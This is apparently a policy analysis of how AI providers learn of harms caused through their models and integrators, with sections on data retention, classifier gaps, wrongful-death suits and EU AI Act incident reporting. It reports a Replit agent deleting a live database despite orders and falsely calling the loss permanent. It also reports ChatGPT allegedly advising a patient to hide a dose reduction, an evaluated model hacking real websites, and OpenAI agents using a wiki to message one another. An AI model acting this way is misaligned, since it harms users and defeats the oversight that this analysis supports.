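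On 1 September, about two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in response to its customers' complaints. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported the release of Fable 5.1 that day. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

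A customer can keep its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen or leaked credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. One customer said that the customer keeps custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

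According to its description, OpenAI gets a category and a severity for each alert, so it can at least count alerts and suspend a customer. Anthropic announced that flags go to the customer and did not mention a copy or summary for itself. If a bank's agent deletes records without permission, Anthropic's detector may alert the bank but not Anthropic's own incident team.

Even with a category and a severity, a provider would know little. The researchers in Anthropic's study of API tool calls often couldn't tell real backdoors from security evaluations, even though they had the text. An alert labeled only "cyber, severe" could come from a criminal intrusion, a paid security test or a university course. OpenAI would need the customer's help to find out which, and a customer responsible for the harm has little reason to help.

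The strongest privacy objection is that software still has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" does not mean "our systems can't see it". When that article appeared, neither company had explained how its detectors would read data that its employees couldn't, or published an independent audit.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposed combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a program works on it, so that even the people who operate the machine can't see the data. Remote attestation lets a customer check which program is running on that machine. Tetali also listed remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because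 the customer has approved one version of the detector, but the provider wants to change it quickly when a new kind of attack appears.

Stored data also carries risks, whatever the provider intends. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their conversations. Neither company has said whether a court hearing a lawsuit against the provider could reach logs in a customer's own storage.

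### What each route stores now

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards were still being rolled out in phases in late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers could temporarily use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications, and some products built on Claude could extend this option to their business customers. On Bedrock, the option runs until 31 December 2026.

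During this period, Anthropic has less of the protection it called essential in August. Its real-time classifiers still run, but it has no stored text from these customers to search for attacks spread over several days. Anthropic says it may change or withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse, which it would first have to detect.

The table is based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS as of autumn 2026. For the Google and Microsoft clouds, it covers only Anthropic's most capable models.

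| Route | What the company keeps, and for how long | Who may read it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer apps | Conversations in the user's account; the 30-day rule for covered models changes nothing here | Anthropic, for example after a flag | October 2026 |
| OpenAI API, standard settings | Prompts, responses and classifier results, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI | November 2026 |
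| Anthropic API, covered models | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No text; images that may show child sexual abuse | Nobody at OpenAI, except for those images | November 2026 |
| Anthropic API, zero data retention | No prompts or outputs after processing | Nobody at Anthropic | November 2026 |
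| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable models | All prompts and outputs, inside AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, inside AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, covered Claude models | All prompts and outputs, inside Google's cloud, for 30 days | Anthropic's guidance names no reader | October 2026 |
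| Microsoft Foundry, covered Claude models | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days; the customer sets retention for each Azure subscription | Anthropic, for flagged content | October 2026 |

The table leaves out OpenAI's models in Foundry, which Microsoft controls, and Google's Gemini models. Google both provides Gemini and runs the cloud that hosts it.

Consumer apps are the steadiest source of stored conversations. Zero data retention is a business product that OpenAI doesn't offer on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Large integrators can sometimes arrange it through the sales team, so how much API traffic a provider can see depends on contracts, as well as on models and cloud settings.

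On the API, the settings can also differ within one customer, because OpenAI lets an organisation choose them for each project. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the safety logs but still lets them use features that store conversations for their own purposes. A conversation can therefore be stored on OpenAI's servers, where the integrator can retrieve it, without appearing in the logs that OpenAI uses to look for abuse.

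Where data is stored also affects what OpenAI can see. An integrator that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must first get approval for a special arrangement, such as Modified Abuse Monitoring, zero data retention or Private Retention. Each arrangement reduces what OpenAI keeps or who may read it, though OpenAI doesn't always lose all visibility, because Safety Retention is also an option. An integrator that chooses European storage for legal reasons is therefore likely to be less visible to OpenAI than one with standard settings, even though the EU AI Act's duties concerning serious incidents apply to the provider either way.

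### Blind spots in systems that the provider runs

A provider does not necessarily see everything in its own systems. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily, but said of other organisations' use, "We know less about the precise nature of its use". Six months later, it disclosed a large gap in a system under its own control.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report concerned platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and judge their answers, so Anthropic can use the judgements in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic.

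About 50,000 people had access to the models and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many of the vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even a small group with few resources from trying to build a known type of weapon.

A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking on these platforms. It also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no flags from those platforms. A provider cannot tell from an absence of flags alone whether no one has asked for anything dangerous or the detector is off.

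Anthropic still had the transcripts, however, so after discovering the gap it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the affected months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers to test the model. Staff read those 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content could have both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

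Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The search makes widespread misuse less likely, but this depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous transcripts, since staff read only 92 transcripts themselves. The red-teaming group can't be assumed harmless, because Anthropic acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired a hostile person during this period, and that a red-teaming job would have given that person the access they needed.

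By subtraction, 378 marked transcripts came from red-teaming (1,197 − 757 − 62). Finding no clear misuse in 30 randomly chosen transcripts is reassuring, but it would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in as many as 34 of the 378. Reading all 378 would have been manageable and much more conclusive.

As a result, Anthropic now rates the risk in February from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low. It had originally rated that risk as very low, without considering the feedback platforms. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic had learned that its safeguards covered less of its traffic than it thought, which it said made other unknown problems of the same sort more likely. It had found no new victim or attack.

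*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's confidence that its automated monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. In 141,006 cases during evaluations, a model had open internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, some of which this monitoring had not previously covered.

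These failures are easier to correct in first-party traffic than in third-party traffic. Anthropic could correct what it knew about the feedback platforms because it had kept the conversations and was allowed to search them. If a classifier had failed for eleven months on traffic with zero data retention, Anthropic would have had no text to check afterwards. On Bedrock, it would have needed AWS to check, and AWS would have had at most the last 30 days of traffic.

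Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms from an outsider rather than from its own detectors. In April 2026, this person told the company that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models beyond their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

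## How a provider learns that harm followed

Anthropic searched the transcripts from its feedback platforms for dangerous conversations, but the transcripts could not have shown whether anybody later acted on one. A log records what a person typed and what the model wrote, while harms such as taking the wrong dose, losing money or getting hurt happen outside the conversation.

The log sometimes shows part of the outcome. A person may come back and write that the advice made them ill, or an agent's next request may include an error message showing that a folder is gone. Deaths are the least likely to appear this way. Someone who has died sends no more messages, and the provider sees an inactive account, just as it does when people lose interest or switch to a competitor.

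For the rest, the provider depends on news from outside. Who hears first depends largely on the route.

| Signal | Provider's own app | Integrator's product on the direct API | Integrator's product on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later messages about the harm | Provider | Integrator; provider, if it still has the text and can link it | Integrator; AWS, if it stores the text |
| Report button or support request | Provider | Integrator | Integrator |
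| Police inquiry | Provider | Usually the integrator, whose name is on the product | Usually the integrator |
| Lawsuit | Provider | Integrator; provider, if the plaintiff sues it too | Integrator; provider, if the plaintiff sues it too |
| Press report or outside test | Provider, which the report will probably name | Integrator; provider, if somebody identifies the model | Integrator; provider, if somebody identifies the model |

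Identifying the model can be hard even for people who try. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a toy-safety report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) looked for the models behind the talking toys they had bought. Neither the packaging nor the product page for a robot called Miko 3 named one. The maker of a stuffed rocket mentioned OpenAI and Perplexity only in the fine print, in a list of companies that may receive a child's information. A parent would most likely complain about either toy to the toy company.

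Official investigations don't always connect a death to a chatbot. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote a plan to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days. The recorded cause could have been the same if she had run out of pills, so a search of death records would not alert OpenAI to the case.

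In Lebanon, the police apparently looked at the conversations of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. His family says the investigators named long exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussions as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). News of the lawsuit came in October, almost six months after his death.

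A provider can also receive a warning and fail to act on it. Paul Hebert, who is suing OpenAI over psychological harm, alleges that the company left four notifications about suicide unanswered in 2025, Tech Observer reports. In its lawsuit over a mass shooting at a school, British Columbia accuses OpenAI of not reporting the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

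### What OpenAI could see in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for schoolwork, on a paid account with the memory feature turned on. OpenAI therefore had his messages, the photographs he uploaded and an account that linked them, which is nearly everything a provider can have on any route.

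Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in their son's ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content. The classifier's confidence was above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

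Much depends on the threshold. A provider that reviewed only messages scoring above 90% would have had 23 to read over about seven months. Reviewers who saw each message separately could overlook so few, but 23 is a lot for one teenager's account. The last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A person who had read the earlier messages would have understood it at once, so the failure seems to come from scoring the image without its context.

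These are allegations, and the complaint mixes what OpenAI's systems recorded with what they could have found. For instance, the parents allege that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which doesn't mean that OpenAI ran one. Where the parents present the scores, they don't explain how their lawyers obtained them. A flag in a database also doesn't show that any employee read the message.

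Even on the parents' account, nothing in OpenAI's systems established that their son had died. They found the conversations by searching his devices, and allege that OpenAI's role would otherwise have "remained hidden forever". They sued in August 2025, more than four months after his death. If he had deleted the conversations or his parents had been unable to unlock his phone, OpenAI would still have had 377 flagged messages and an inactive account.

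In November 2025, OpenAI argued in court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats showed it had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who called the response "disturbing" and said the boy had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

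Both sides rely on the same conversations. The parents quote a message in which their son wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI uses that history to argue that the causes lay elsewhere, and adds that he told ChatGPT he had asked people for help and been ignored. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats without enough context. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. So even with a complete log and a known death, people can disagree about whether the model caused the death.

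No court had settled that question by August 2026. In February, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the coordinated cases. In August, the trial judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Wan family's suit joined the same proceeding in October.

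### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

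OpenAI worked with mental-health clinicians to define the conversations it wanted to find, then used automated detection to estimate how common they were. It called the analysis initial and warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the results considerably.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that only 0.05% of users really show signs of planning, and that the detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It will then flag about 0.15% of users, the same share that OpenAI published, and two-thirds of them will be false alarms. The detector can also undercount, since people may hide their plans or describe them in words that it misses.

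Even a perfect count would measure only how many people wrote certain things. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people die by suicide each year, or about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,400 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect. The true number is probably different because ChatGPT's users aren't representative of the world's population. Even if all 1,400 had shown signs that week, they would make up only about 0.1% of the people flagged. OpenAI can't tell from the conversations which of the flagged users died, or whether ChatGPT made any of the deaths more or less likely.

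OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of this kind, or an equivalent for products built on its API. An API estimate would be harder to produce. Safety identifiers are optional and someone who uses two apps may appear as two people, so OpenAI would have trouble counting people. Products with zero data retention would leave no stored text to analyze later. OpenAI could also learn little about any one product from a single average, since far more people probably talk about suicide in a companion app than in an invoicing app.

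### A teddy bear on the API

Murray and colleagues also tested how the toys behaved. They bought four and got three to work well enough to test, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default, but the owner could choose another model through a web page. The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

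In short exchanges, Kumma usually gave a little information about drugs or sex and then changed the subject. On its default settings, it also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In longer conversations it became sexually explicit. When a researcher mentioned one sexual topic, Kumma went into detail and introduced others, including role play between teachers and students. FoloToy offered no setting for the user's age.

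The two other toys refused more often, though Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, told a researcher where to look for matches. Unlike Kumma, Miko 3 retained little from earlier prompts, which made it less engaging but gave conversations fewer ways to drift toward sex.

Murray and colleagues call the replies they print a sample and don't report how often Kumma gave such answers. They concede that a child would be unlikely to ask some of the questions in the same way. Because the researchers found the problem by testing, no child had to be harmed first, but the test also can't show whether any child had heard similar answers or what effect they had.

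Before publishing, the group asked OpenAI for its position on companies that use its models in products for children. OpenAI replied that its usage policies require companies to "keep minors safe" and that it monitors its services for violations. The report came out on 13 November 2025. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, and FoloToy stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit.

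In a fuller statement that appears in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer on the API and that it monitors and enforces them. It did not mention any flag from before the report. OpenAI may have had one without disclosing it, but the timing suggests that it acted because people outside the company had bought the bear and talked to it.

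The press coverage also shows how a finding can be attributed to the wrong provider. Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG found the Kumma bear giving details about how to find and light matches. Kumma told the researchers where to find matches while running on GPT-4o, but it gave them step-by-step instructions for lighting one when they had switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Someone relying on the news report could blame OpenAI's model for those instructions. OpenAI would not find that conversation in its logs, and Mistral might never hear about it.

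Kumma was on sale again by December. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the suspension, so the public evidence that the bear had improved came from PIRG, which had also found the original problem.

PIRG later looked at what providers ask before they give a developer access. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI wanted only basic details, such as an email address and a payment card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. If a provider doesn't ask, it may have to infer from the requests that children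 are using the product, and even if it asks, it has to rely on the developer's answer.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Damage by a coding agent can be easier to establish than psychological harm, because the owner of a database can check whether it still exists. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds software from a user's description. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, even though he had told it to make no further changes.

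Lemkin posted about the deletion on X as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within days. He called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes, including separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Replit ran both the agent and the database, so it could check what was missing and repair the product.

The agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A provider that had only the text of the session might therefore have recorded the loss as permanent. Agents can also wrongly report success, for instance by saying that a backup succeeded when no backup exists.

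Masad didn't name a model in his public apology, and most coverage treated the deletion as Replit's failure. Replit had said publicly that its agent used Anthropic's Claude models. Claude is therefore a likely candidate, but this doesn't establish which model ran in this session or how the requests reached it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have commented. If the model was Claude, Anthropic could have learned of the damage from posts on X, but it would have needed Replit's help to find the requests.

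### What integrators know and what they must pass on

In 2025, the standard commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic required business customers to report unauthorised access to their accounts. Anthropic's terms also required them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about compliance with its usage policy. Neither company's terms included a general duty to tell the provider when an end user was harmed. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which could include such a duty but are rarely public.

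Under the Code of Practice, providers commit to telling integrators and others about channels for reporting serious incidents. That makes reporting easier for an integrator that wants to do it, but the commitment binds only the providers that signed. (The law attaches its own deadlines to some incidents once a provider knows about them.)

An integrator also has reasons to keep quiet. FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models the day after its problem became public, and a toy company that voluntarily reported a similar problem could fear the same. A written report might also become evidence in a lawsuit. A provider that wants to hear about accidents should promise not to suspend an integrator merely for reporting one, as long as the integrator fixes the problem.

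Some third-party integrators know much more about outcomes than any provider does. If a clinic uses a model to draft advice about medication, its doctors see the patient again, order blood tests and hear from the hospital. If a bank's agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the bank can see the money leave and work out the exact loss, and the customer will call. OpenAI or Anthropic would at best have the request that started the payment.

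According to the complaint in the Wan case, ChatGPT praised Wan for refusing a blood test that could have exposed her falling drug levels, and advised her not to mention the reduction before a doctor's appointment. OpenAI had the conversation, while her doctors could measure what was happening to her. If a clinic had run the chatbot, it could have had the conversation and been able to test her, and a nurse might have noticed the plan in time to stop it.

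This advantage depends on a continuing relationship with the person. FoloToy may never hear from a family again after selling them a bear. The maker of a companion app can see that a user has left but know no more about why than OpenAI would. Even a clinic may see that a patient got worse without realising that the model's advice was to blame, especially if a doctor approved the draft.

The provider also doesn't learn what a clinic knows unless somebody passes it on. Suppose a new version of a model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, and 40 clinics each catch one mistake. Each clinic could reasonably blame a typing error and correct the prescription. The provider is the one company all 40 have in common and could recognise the pattern from a handful of reports, but the standard terms of 2025 did not require any of the clinics to send one.

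## When knowledge of a harm becomes a reported incident

If one of those 40 clinics missed the mistake and a patient died, the provider could have to report the death after receiving a letter from the clinic. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such reporting mandates, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

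Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days and doesn't distinguish between a provider's own products and other companies'. But it is easier to apply to the provider's own products, because the model's provider must report serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines in terms of AI systems. When a clinic builds a system on the provider's model, that system isn't the provider's.

Recital 115 of the Act helps to close this gap, although recitals only explain the Act's articles and create no duties of their own. Under the recital (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*), the provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A clinic that runs its product on a model is using the model, so a death that the model causes through a third-party integration can count as a serious incident.

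The company that built the integration may have no such duty itself. The Act's other reporting duty, in Article 73, binds only providers of high-risk AI systems, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the AI Act's reporting system depends on the model's provider, which often knows the least about what happened. (Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may still oblige an integrator to report.)

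### What signatories have to monitor

The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and lists xAI as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. A provider that hasn't signed still has to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it hasn't committed to the Code's deadlines.

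*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the commitments of signatories to its Safety and Security chapter. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model reaches the market. A signatory that runs its own products on its model commits to monitoring the model "as part of these AI systems". OpenAI therefore has to monitor its models inside ChatGPT and Codex.

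Measure 3.5 has no matching sentence about other companies' products. Instead, signatories will "take into account" 11 example methods. Several of these could reach third-party integrations, such as collecting feedback from end users, providing incident forms or anonymous channels, searching public forums and social media, and analysing metadata. But a signatory can take a method into account without using it. For example, OpenAI could consider a feedback channel for families who own talking toys, decide against it, and still comply with this part of the Code.

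Signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators access to their most capable models, with some exceptions. This access is to the model itself, so an evaluator could study GPT-4o at length without learning how a teddy bear with FoloToy's system prompt talks to children.

A signatory still can't ignore integrations. Its monitoring must gather information about the model's effects, many of which occur in other companies' products. The monitoring must also be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider that sold most of its model's output through the API but monitored only its own chat app would have trouble defending that as appropriate.

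This argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, for instance from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Monitoring for these might never detect a health app that occasionally recommends the wrong dose, even though a single death caused by that dose is a serious incident.

Under Measure 9.1, signatories will look for serious incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. PIRG's report on the Kumma bear and Lemkin's posts about his deleted database are sources of this kind, even though neither concerned a provider's own product.

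The commitment to tell integrators and others about reporting channels is weaker, because it covers direct channels only "if available". A help page with an email address might satisfy it, and it is unclear whether a signatory without a channel has to create one.

### The contents of a report and the deadlines

Under Measure 9.2, a full report has nine parts. Seven belong in the initial report: the dates of the incident, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, can come later. So can patterns from the provider's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

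Signatories provide all of this "to the best of their knowledge" and record in the report any information they lack. A provider that has no copy of the conversation because the integrator had zero data retention can and should therefore still file a report. But signatories also commit to investigating causes and effects, so they can't leave the difficult parts blank without trying to find the answers.

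The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. Signatories have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. They then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike the Code, Article 3(49) of the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of harm.

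All four periods run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the day of the death or the day the integrator found out. A signatory has to report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Measure 9.3 doesn't quantify that likelihood.

### Two deaths and one model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take painkillers with her cold medicine. The chatbot overlooks that both contain the same drug and tells her she can. She follows the advice for several days and dies of liver failure. Her sister finds the conversation on her phone and writes to the company whose name is on the app.

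In one version of this invented case, the woman used the provider's own chat app, and in the other she used a pharmacy's app that runs on the same model through the provider's direct API. The provider keeps API traffic for 30 days. No classifier flagged the conversation, which looked like an ordinary question about medicine.

| Date | Provider's own chat app | Pharmacy's app on the direct API |
|---|---|---|
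| 1 March | The woman asks her question | The woman asks her question |
| 9 March | She dies | She dies |
| 20 March | The provider receives her sister's letter and finds the conversation | The pharmacy receives her sister's letter |
| 30 March | Initial report due | No report due |
| 31 March | The conversation is still in her account | The provider deletes its copy |
| 11 May | | A newspaper names the pharmacy's app |
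| 14 May | | The provider reads the article and finds the pharmacy among its customers |
| 24 May | | Initial report due, if the provider became aware on 14 May |
| 5 June | | The pharmacy confirms which model answered |
| 15 June | | Initial report due, if the provider became aware on 5 June |

In the first version, the AI Office hears about the death three weeks after it happened. In the second, it hears at least 11 weeks after, and perhaps 14, although nobody has missed a deadline. The provider also has much less to report by then. It can name the victim and the app, but the root-cause analysis depends on whether the pharmacy kept the conversation and is willing to share it.

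The three weeks between 14 May and 5 June are open to dispute. On 14 May, the provider knows that someone died after using an app built by one of its customers, a pharmacy. If the pharmacy uses no other model, that should be enough for a reasonable suspicion, and the provider should file by 24 May. If the app sends some questions to this model and others to two competitors' models, the provider could argue that it doesn't yet know that its model was involved. The competitors could argue the same, and all three providers might wait for the pharmacy to answer.

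In the second version, the death might also never become a reported incident. The pharmacy's support desk might apologise to the sister and close the case, or the pharmacy's lawyers might advise it to say nothing. The newspaper might never hear of the death. If the app ran on Amazon Bedrock, the provider could read the article and still not find the pharmacy among its customers, because AWS holds that account.

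Information can also fail to get through because regulators divide the work. The AI Office supervises models, and AI systems from the same company as the model. National authorities supervise most other systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In the first version, the AI Office is responsible for both the chat app and the model. In the second, a national authority investigating the pharmacy's app would have to find out which model the app uses and pass the case on to the AI Office.

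### Whether the Code rewards not looking

These rules could give providers a reason not to ask integrators about harm. A provider that never hears about the pharmacy's app can't miss the ten-day deadline. If it does hear, it has to investigate and report, and a serious incident or near miss can require it to reassess its safety framework and update the model report it gave the AI Office. Similarly, signatories have to keep a description of how their model is integrated into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

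Several commitments count against this reading. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them, so a provider can break the law by failing to look, even if it never learns of a particular death. Signatories must review outside sources whether or not anyone has written to them. They also use information about near misses to identify systemic risks, so near misses matter before any harm occurs.

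In one of the Code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues observe that information about an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time the signatory becomes aware of it. Signatories therefore need processes for documenting relevant information beforehand. The woman's deleted conversation is an example of such a loss. The recital doesn't specify how long a provider should keep its traffic.

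The same recital makes reporting less risky by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help providers in dealing with the AI Office, but it may help less against a family's lawyers. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

So the cynical reading is wrong about what signatories have promised, but more accurate about what a regulator can easily enforce. The AI Office can show that a report came late if it can establish when the provider learned of its model's involvement, and an email may be enough for that. To show that a provider didn't look hard enough, it has to decide how much monitoring would have been appropriate and then find out how much the provider did. A provider that wants to avoid trouble therefore has a clear reason to report the deaths it knows about,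 and a weaker reason to build a channel for hearing about more.

The AI Office does have ways to find out. When it first used its new powers in August 2026, it asked providers how they monitor their models after release. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Employees and contractors can send it anonymous tips, and integrators can complain if they suspect that a provider has broken its duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so the sister could not use it to complain that the provider had failed to report the death.

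### Official reports since August 2026

The Commission published a reporting template for systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template seems to lack a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since act legal remarked that one would expect such a field. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not the duty in Article 55.

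Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Some legal experts argued that the Act did not cover these incidents because the models were still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with the AI platform Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future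 incidents may not be.

The clearest public confirmation of a report concerns DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. From 11 May to 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results and leave links for one another. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. Without that date, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported on time.

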